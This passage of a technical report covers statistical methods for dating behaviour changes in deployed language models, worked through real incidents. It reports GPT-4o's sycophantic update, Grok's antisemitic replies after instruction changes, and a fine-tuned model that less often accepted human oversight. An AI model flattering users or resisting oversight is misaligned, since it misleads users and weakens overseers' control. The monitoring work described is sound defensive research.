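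The lower set fails because the outputs from T onwards now tend to rank lower and lower. If each output were worse than the one before, a gambler with λ = −1 would hold about 28 units on average after eleven outputs, enough to exclude the true onset at a threshold of 20. The set then tends to start too late, and the company clears customer reports that it should have checked.

In a log of fixed length, the company can get a bound like U by shuffling only the outputs up to t and using a score that depends only on those outputs. The resulting set contains the last stable output with probability at least 1 − α. For the July log of ten passes and ten failures, the set includes every candidate up to 11, so the stable period ended by 11 July.

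No method can give a useful bound in the other direction if it must allow for every kind of drift. Suppose the drift began on 15 July, and compare this log with an otherwise identical one in which a much fainter decline had already begun on 1 July. As the early decline gets fainter, the total variation distance between the two logs approaches zero. A 95 per cent set must contain 1 July at least 95 per cent of the time for the second log, so it must do the same for the first. The same argument applies to any other date before 15 July. To rule out early dates, the company has to assume that drift has some minimum speed, or estimate a date other than the start of the drift.

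### Onset or threshold

Vogt and Dette (2014), in *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes*, estimate the onset, the date when a stable series begins to vary. For each date, they compare the running totals up to then with those a constant average would produce. The difference stays near zero during the stable period and grows afterwards. The estimate depends on when the difference passes a threshold, which they choose so that, in a long enough log, the estimate falls before the true onset with probability at most α. Like the upper set, the estimate limits how late the onset can be.

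The estimate is slow to improve. Vogt and Dette show that its error, as a share of the log, shrinks in proportion to

(τ/√n)^(1/κ)

where n is the number of outputs, τ is the threshold, which grows slowly with n, and κ measures how gently their measure leaves zero. For a mean that starts to fall in a straight line, κ is 2. If we ignore the growth of τ, halving the error then takes about 16 times as many outputs over the same period. If the fall starts like a parabola, κ is 3 and it takes 64 times as many.

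The company may care more about when the decline became harmful. *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?* (2020) defines the first relevant deviation as the first time the mean differs from a benchmark by at least a chosen amount Δ. In *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, Bastian and Dette (2025) use the average of an initial period as the benchmark and compare it with averages over later windows of many lengths. Long windows suit smooth changes, and short ones suit jumps. They estimate the time of the first relevant deviation as the end of the first window whose average differs from the benchmark by at least Δ minus an allowance for noise.

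The estimated date can depend heavily on Δ. For July minimum temperatures in Melbourne, measured against the average up to 1950, their method dates a deviation of 0.5 degrees to 1950, one of 1 degree to 1972 and one of 1.5 degrees to 1990.

Suppose the company's pass rate falls by 0.3 points a night for 40 nights, from 90 to 78 per cent, with the onset on 1 July. The rate drops below 85 per cent on 17 July and below 80 per cent on 3 August, while a single-change method would probably give a date of about 20 July. Someone looking for the cause needs the onset date, but someone deciding which customer reports to recheck needs the date the rate crossed a threshold, and should choose that threshold before seeing the results. If nobody can agree on a threshold, Bastian and Dette's method can find the largest deviation that the data support, while still controlling the error rate in long logs.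 For Melbourne temperatures, that deviation is about 1.5 degrees.

In their simulations, the threshold date lay 79 per cent of the way through a log of 500 outputs. With independent noise, the estimated dates averaged 81 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. When each output's noise carried over to the next, they averaged 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 points. In some runs, the estimate fell on an earlier peak, at 57 per cent, that reached only 70 per cent of the threshold.

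This method gives a single date but no confidence set. For pass/fail grades, a company can build a set that is valid for a log of any length if it assumes the outputs are independent and the pass rate never rises. For each candidate date, it counts the passes in the seven nights before and the seven nights after. If the rate crossed 85 per cent on that date, every earlier output passed with probability at least 0.85 and every later one with probability at most 0.85. With 350 outputs in each week, the company excludes the candidate if the week before has 283 passes or fewer, or the week after has 311 or more. At the true date, each of these results has a probability below 2.5 per cent, so the set has at least 95 per cent coverage.

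For the slide in July, this set would run from about 1 July to 2 August, which is too wide to be much use. With 500 outputs a night, it would run from about 9 to 24 July.

### Several sharp changes

CONCH extends exactly to a log with several sharp changes. Each candidate is then a list of positions, such as (5, 10), and a reshuffle may move outputs only within the segments those positions mark off. Hore and Ramdas show that the same counting argument gives a set of lists that contains the true list with probability at least 1 − α.

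In the log of five passes, five failures and five passes, the list (5, 10) has only one arrangement, so its p-value is 1. The lists (4, 10), (6, 10), (5, 9) and (5, 11) have six arrangements each, so no score can exclude them at 95 per cent. Any list with both dates wrong has at least 21 arrangements, so a good enough score could exclude it.

Hore and Ramdas assume for simplicity that the number of changes is known. If it isn't, the company can test lists of change dates of every length up to some maximum. It needs no correction for multiple testing, because only one list is true. The length of the shortest list that isn't rejected is a lower limit on the number of changes. The tests give no useful upper limit, because splitting a stable period in two leaves both parts exchangeable.

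The main obstacle to the exact method is the number of possible lists of change points. A log of 1,500 outputs with four changes has about 210 billion lists, and 300 reshuffles for each would require 63 trillion scores. The method is practical for nightly pass rates. Sixty nights with two changes give 1,711 lists and about half a million scores, and three changes give about ten million scores.

For longer logs, Hore and Ramdas propose CONCH-SEG:

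1. Estimate all the changepoints with an existing method.
2. Cut the log halfway between neighbouring estimates, so that each piece should contain one change.
3. Run CONCH on each piece and combine the sets.

They tried it on 1,500 normally distributed outputs with a standard deviation of 1 and four changes in the mean, using the kernel method for the first step:

| True changepoint | Size of the shift | Kernel estimate | CONCH-SEG set |
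|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 150 | 145 to 152 |
| 500 | 1 | 497 | 483 to 515 |
| 820 | 3.5 | 820 | 820 to 821 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 1,091 | 1,084 to 1,103 |

All four sets contain the true changepoint, and the sets are wider for smaller shifts, as the rule of thumb predicts. However, these results come from a single log, and its shifts, measured in standard deviations, are at least three times as large as a fall from 90 to 78 per cent.

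CONCH-SEG has no exact guarantee because it uses the same outputs to place the cuts and to build the confidence sets. A different order of outputs within a piece might have put the cuts elsewhere, so once the cuts are fixed, the possible orders are no longer equally likely.

Hore and Ramdas fix this by cross-fitting. They estimate the cuts from the odd-numbered outputs and run CONCH on the even-numbered ones, then swap the two halves and keep every position that either run returns. They need both runs because the proof covers a changepoint only when CONCH runs on the half that contains it.

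For independent outputs, the proof guarantees that each changepoint's confidence set has coverage of at least (1 − α) times the probability that the cuts isolate that changepoint. If the cuts isolate it 90 per cent of the time, a 95 per cent set has coverage of at least 85.5 per cent. This lower bound approaches 95 per cent as the segments get longer, if the first step finds the right number of changes, places them accurately relative to the length of the shortest segment, and does not bunch its estimates together. To cover four changes at once, each set needs an error rate of α/4. In the reported experiments, cross-fitting made little difference to the results.

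The first step is the weak point for evaluation logs. In the earlier comparison of estimators, the kernel method almost never located a shift of half a standard deviation, and the company's fall is even smaller. If the first step misses a change, a piece may contain two changes, and CONCH has no valid candidate in that piece. A gradual decline causes a different error, since a method that looks for sharp changes may report a series of sudden drops that never happened.

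Cutting the log at dates taken from records avoids using the data twice. If the company knows that an engineer replaced the table-name software on 8 July, it can cut the log at that date without looking at the grades. Any change on 8 July then falls between the two pieces, and CONCH's exact guarantee still holds in each piece that contains one other sharp change.

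## Known changes in deployed models as test cases

Nobody seems to have tried conformal localization on a real log of model evaluations. Two searches of arXiv found no example. The closest is a film-review experiment, run by Dandapanthula and Ramdas and also by Hore and Ramdas, but the researchers chose the changepoint themselves and used a language model only to score the reviews.

Research on deployed models has mostly aimed to raise an alarm when behaviour changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as online changepoint detection, which produces an alarm time. It adds that a realistic change may be in how each output depends on earlier ones, and that the behaviour may keep changing afterwards. The basic version of CONCH does not allow for either possibility.

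The published material is still enough to estimate what the method could have done. Independent trackers have flagged dozens of suspected changes, and developers have published the true dates of several faults.

### Tracking the first token

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next token. Some services return the 5 to 20 highest ones with each token they produce. They vary slightly between identical requests, so a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a statistical test instead:

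1. Send the single letter "x" to the service ten times in each of two periods, asking for one token of output.
2. Average each token's log-probability over each period. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.
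4. Shuffle the twenty responses between the periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They had fine-tuned the models, removed some of their weights or added random noise. They compared the test with two others, one based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions and one that compares 50-token responses to 25 prompts. The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5:

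| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| First-token log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The uncertainty ranges of the first two AUCs overlap, so the one-token test's clearest advantages are its price and its sensitivity to small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra test required the removal of one in sixteen and the comparison of longer responses required the removal of half. All three were poor at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less.

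### 189 endpoints and 37 flags

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. Nobody outside the providers knew when these endpoints had changed, so the researchers chose an alarm threshold by judgement. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, and flagged a change if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The live monitor was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory test and may have missed many small changes.

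It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so at most 35 were separate events. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37. Most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also changed more often, about 1.1 times a year compared with 0.3 for the others, judging by the totals for each provider. A user might have expected the opposite, since the published weights of an open model stay the same.

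No provider confirmed any of the flags. The researchers asked providers about some of the earlier flags in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Adding confidence sets to the flags

How soon the monitor flags a change depends on the size of the change. After a sudden change, new responses gradually fill the later window, so the difference grows for 24 hours. A change of 2.0 crosses the threshold after about 12 hours, and a change of 1.2 after about 20. The monitor gives no range of dates to show this uncertainty.

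CONCH could compute a confidence set for the date of the change from the stored responses. Each observation would be the list of log-probabilities from one response, and the plausibility score could be the same comparison of the 24 responses on either side of the candidate changepoint. That score depends on the order of the responses, as CONCH requires, though a likelihood ratio would usually give a narrower set.

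Dependence between hourly measurements limits how precisely a change can be dated. If single hours are exchangeable, a good score can narrow the time of a clean switch to one hour once there are at least 19 responses on each side. If only whole days are exchangeable, narrowing it to one day takes 19 days on each side.

The flags also determine which logs to analyse. If a flag determines where the log ends, the analysis needs a confidence set designed for use after an alarm. If the log is a calendar month fixed in advance, the selection matters little for a change far above the threshold, because such a change almost always causes a flag. Getting every published set right at once would require an error rate of 0.05/189 (about 0.00026) for each endpoint and at least 3,779 reshuffles per candidate.

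Some endpoints need a changepoint model that allows for several changes. For example, the monitor flagged three changes to Hermes 4 405B on Nebius between August and October 2025.

### Changes that may not matter to users

A dated shift in log-probabilities does not necessarily mean that quality fell. One flagged endpoint, hosted by Chutes, began returning different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change in tokenization. The test can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may leave every answer as useful as before, and it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

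Quality can also decline without changing the first token. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would hardly affect how an answer begins. A tracker that queries the model directly would not detect a flaw in a product's own system prompt.

The company with the database queries should therefore date its grades separately. If the set for the log-probabilities contains 9 and 10 July, while the set for the grades runs from 20 to 25 July, something later probably lowered the pass rate. If the two sets overlap, the tracker at least gives the company a version to test first.

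### A tracker with one confirmed date

Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* avoids the need for them by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the same token appears every time. Hourly checks cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year on the inexpensive services in the live trial.

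In that trial, the researchers sampled 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for the same model on 23 January, but this is weaker evidence for those two changes because each host may have chosen its own date.

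The Mistral change would be a good first trial for CONCH, because the true date is public and the switch was to an entirely different model. Even a perfectly clean switch near the middle of the 23 days would leave three candidates in the 95 per cent confidence set, as in the July log. The trial should also include the 45 endpoints with no lasting change, with "no change" among the candidates. The eight endpoints with a lasting change are the easiest cases, because they stood out by having readings that stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four.

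### Incidents with published timelines

Developers' own accounts give true dates for changes that people noticed in use. The next table summarises four of them:

| Incident | Period | Traffic affected | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude serving faults | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Part, and the share varied | Users |
| GPT-4o sycophancy update | 24 to 29 April 2025 | All of GPT-4o in ChatGPT after a day | Users; some testers had doubts before release |
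| Grok instructions | 7 to 8 July 2025 | The Grok account on X | xAI, the next morning |
| Claude Code changes | 4 March to 20 April 2026 | Different parts at different times | Users |

The formal evaluations before release did not stop any of the Claude or GPT-4o changes. A localizer using the same scores would probably have returned a confidence set covering most of the log.

### Claude in August and September 2025

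Anthropic's serving faults violate nearly every assumption of the single-change model. The routing fault began on 5 August. On 25 August, a misconfiguration made some servers produce the wrong characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones in answers to English prompts, and this affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A third fault, in a compiler, may also have affected Sonnet 4. Anthropic dates the compiler fault's start to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

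Suppose the company had been testing Sonnet 4 on fifty questions a night, with a pass rate of 90 per cent. The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests. Even if all of those had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by only 0.7 points. By the rule of thumb, dating that fall takes about 43,000 outputs, or more than two years of tests, whereas this stage of the fault lasted 24 days.

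The share of affected requests later peaked at 16 per cent, on 31 August. If it had been that high from 29 August until the first fix on 4 September, and misrouted requests had passed 60 per cent of the time, the pass rate would have fallen to about 85 per cent. With only six nights of results after the change, the confidence set would run from about 17 August to the end of the log. It would contain the deployments of 25 and 26 August as well as the real cause, the load-balancing change of 29 August.

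Two customers could also have had quite different logs, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first one, even when it was the wrong server. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The company's confidence set would date only the change in responses to its own requests.

A grader that checked for the specific symptom would have needed far fewer outputs to detect the second fault. Suppose 1 per cent of answers contained stray characters and none had before. A check for such characters needs about 300 outputs on each side, before doubling. An ordinary pass rate needs about 7,000, even if every corrupted answer fails. A company that stored its responses can still run the character check. Anthropic has published the symptom, so the company would not be choosing the metric by searching its own log for the worst result.

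Several things kept the faults hidden from Anthropic. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so evaluations of the finished work missed them. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. User reports rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with what looked like a routine change. Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes. It linked to the full postmortem on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

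### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update fits the single-change model better, if the log ends before OpenAI began to correct the problem. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

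A log that stops on Sunday evening therefore contains one change, spread over about a day, and three nights on the new version. Suppose a team had graded 50 answers a night for flattery and the rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent. After doubling, the rule of thumb gives a confidence set of about 90 outputs, or about two nights. If the prompts were drawn at random and individual answers were exchangeable, three nights might just have been enough.

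With a fixed list of prompts, only whole nights could be swapped. Even if the model switched cleanly after the test of 24 April, 22, 23 and 24 April would all remain candidates for the last night before the change, assuming the log held at least 19 earlier nights. Four nights after the change would be too few to rule out more than one of these dates.

A log that runs into May starts and ends with the same version, so the team would have to use the form of CONCH that tests lists of dates. The prompt change on Sunday adds another date to the list.

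The larger difficulty was choosing what to grade. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. Its other offline tests looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The change would probably not have appeared in a log of database queries. The update also went out in ChatGPT, so a script that used OpenAI's API might never have reached the updated model.

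### Grok's system prompt

xAI's incidents involved sudden changes that lasted only hours. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls one from February 2025, when an edited prompt briefly made Grok censor sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI dated the next to about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt without authorisation. Grok then brought up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, one such question was about a baseball player's salary.

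The July incident shows how a nightly test can miss a change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July brought back some old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies until xAI disabled it, 16 hours after the update. A nightly test at 10 pm would have run an hour before the update and not again until after Grok was disabled.

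Grok's replies on X are public and have exact timestamps, so an outsider could in principle build a much finer log from them. But Platformer reports that someone deleted many of the relevant replies in May. If the worst replies are missing from the log, the change will look smaller, and its apparent date may move.

The start time alone did not identify the cause. xAI ran experiments on the instructions and found three lines responsible, including an instruction for Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

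### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 incident contains up to six changepoints, since each of the three changes to Claude Code had a start and an end:

| Change | Start | End | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default setting |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
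| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | Users of three models |

The true changepoints depend on how someone used the product. A user who kept the default setting and often returned to old sessions could have experienced all six. A nightly script that selected high effort and started a new session each time would have been exposed to only the last two, as would many internal tests. Anthropic says that the second fault appeared only in stale sessions and that an unrelated experiment hid it from staff. The API was unaffected throughout, so a log collected there should contain none of the six changepoints.

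Anthropic released the new instruction on 16 April, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. A user who switched models that day would have seen one changepoint with two possible causes, which the date alone could not separate. Anthropic separated them with a rerun without the instruction, because the 3 per cent drop appeared on both the old and the new model. If the pass rate fell from 90 to 87 per cent, a nightly test of 50 questions would need about 54 nights to date the change, but the instruction was in place for four days.

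Users' own records held more detail than a nightly pass rate. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms broadly match. Records like these could be used to build a confidence set for the date of the change, treating each session as one observation and scoring it by, say, the number of files read before the first edit. The tasks would have to be comparable over time, because harder work could also change how much Claude reads before editing.

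### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in a system's behaviour that its provider does not publicly link to a named version and a date. On their 29-question scorecard, nine companies earned an average of 44 per cent of the available points. Eight publish release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. None of the companies with both a chatbot and a programming interface says which dated version the chatbot uses. One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company made many silent updates.

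Good release notes can make it much easier to locate a change. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases of the underlying model in nineteen months. A company could split a log covering that period at the published release dates. At 50 outputs a night, the average segment would hold about 2,900 outputs, which is enough to date a fall from 95 to 90 per cent but not one from 95 to 94 per cent.

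Contracts may discourage outsiders from collecting such logs. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader rules against competing products. The restrictions probably apply differently to a customer testing its own application than to someone publishing a comparison, but their wording is not always clear.

Teams test an update to decide whether to accept it, so they don't need to date the change. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 coding prompts to seven Claude models and ran each prompt three to five times. The models' database and login functions stayed stable, but their output changed more on tasks that required a structured format such as JSON. Some models returned empty data or added explanations when told to return only code. The researchers chose their pass thresholds by intuition and list statistical calibration as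 an open problem. Their results suggest keeping a separate log for each kind of task, and correcting for selection if a company dates the change only in the log that looks worst.

### Drift that depends on a setting

Kaplan built an instrument to measure changes in a model's disposition, its stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or accepting human oversight. Two of the instrument's three question sets contain 30 questions each, and the six wordings of each question count as one unit.

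The instrument includes a null test, which samples the same model twice and compares the results. In 40 such comparisons on questions about self-interest, the 95 per cent interval excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance. The smallest shift the instrument could detect 80 per cent of the time was about 3 percentage points in the best case, 6.5 to 11 points for models with more variable answers, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. A localizer also needs a null test. If the company runs the localizer on a stretch of the log with no known change, the confidence set should nearly always include "no change".

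Kaplan then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of harmful answers. The table shows how much less often it gave the aligned answer to the self-interest questions than a version trained on correct advice only:

| Harmful share of training data | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
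| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

With reasoning on, the drops at 25, 50 and 75 per cent were too small to distinguish from zero, so a log of those answers would contain almost no trace of the training. Suppose a company adopts the 75 per cent version in June and switches reasoning off in August to save money. Its rate of aligned answers would stay near 95 per cent in June and fall to about 55 per cent in August. CONCH would correctly date the fall to August, although the company adopted the harmfully trained version in June. The company should therefore log the reasoning setting with every answer and run some tests with reasoning off.

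These were deliberate changes to two small models, so the figures do not measure how much ordinary updates shift a model's disposition. Kaplan compared models before and after training and did not try to date a change within a log.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions

A well-known 2023 study shows how a real change in a score can be misread. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences on several tasks. Chishti and colleagues cite its finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent, and say the version had not changed. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that the study explicitly compared different versions.

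Another task asked whether a number was prime, and critics noticed that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, even though neither could distinguish primes from non-primes. If a model had switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime" on 10 July, CONCH could have dated the switch very precisely from the accuracy log, but the change would have looked like a sudden loss of mathematical ability. With equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy would have been 50 per cent before and after the switch, but CONCH could still have dated it from a log of the answers themselves.
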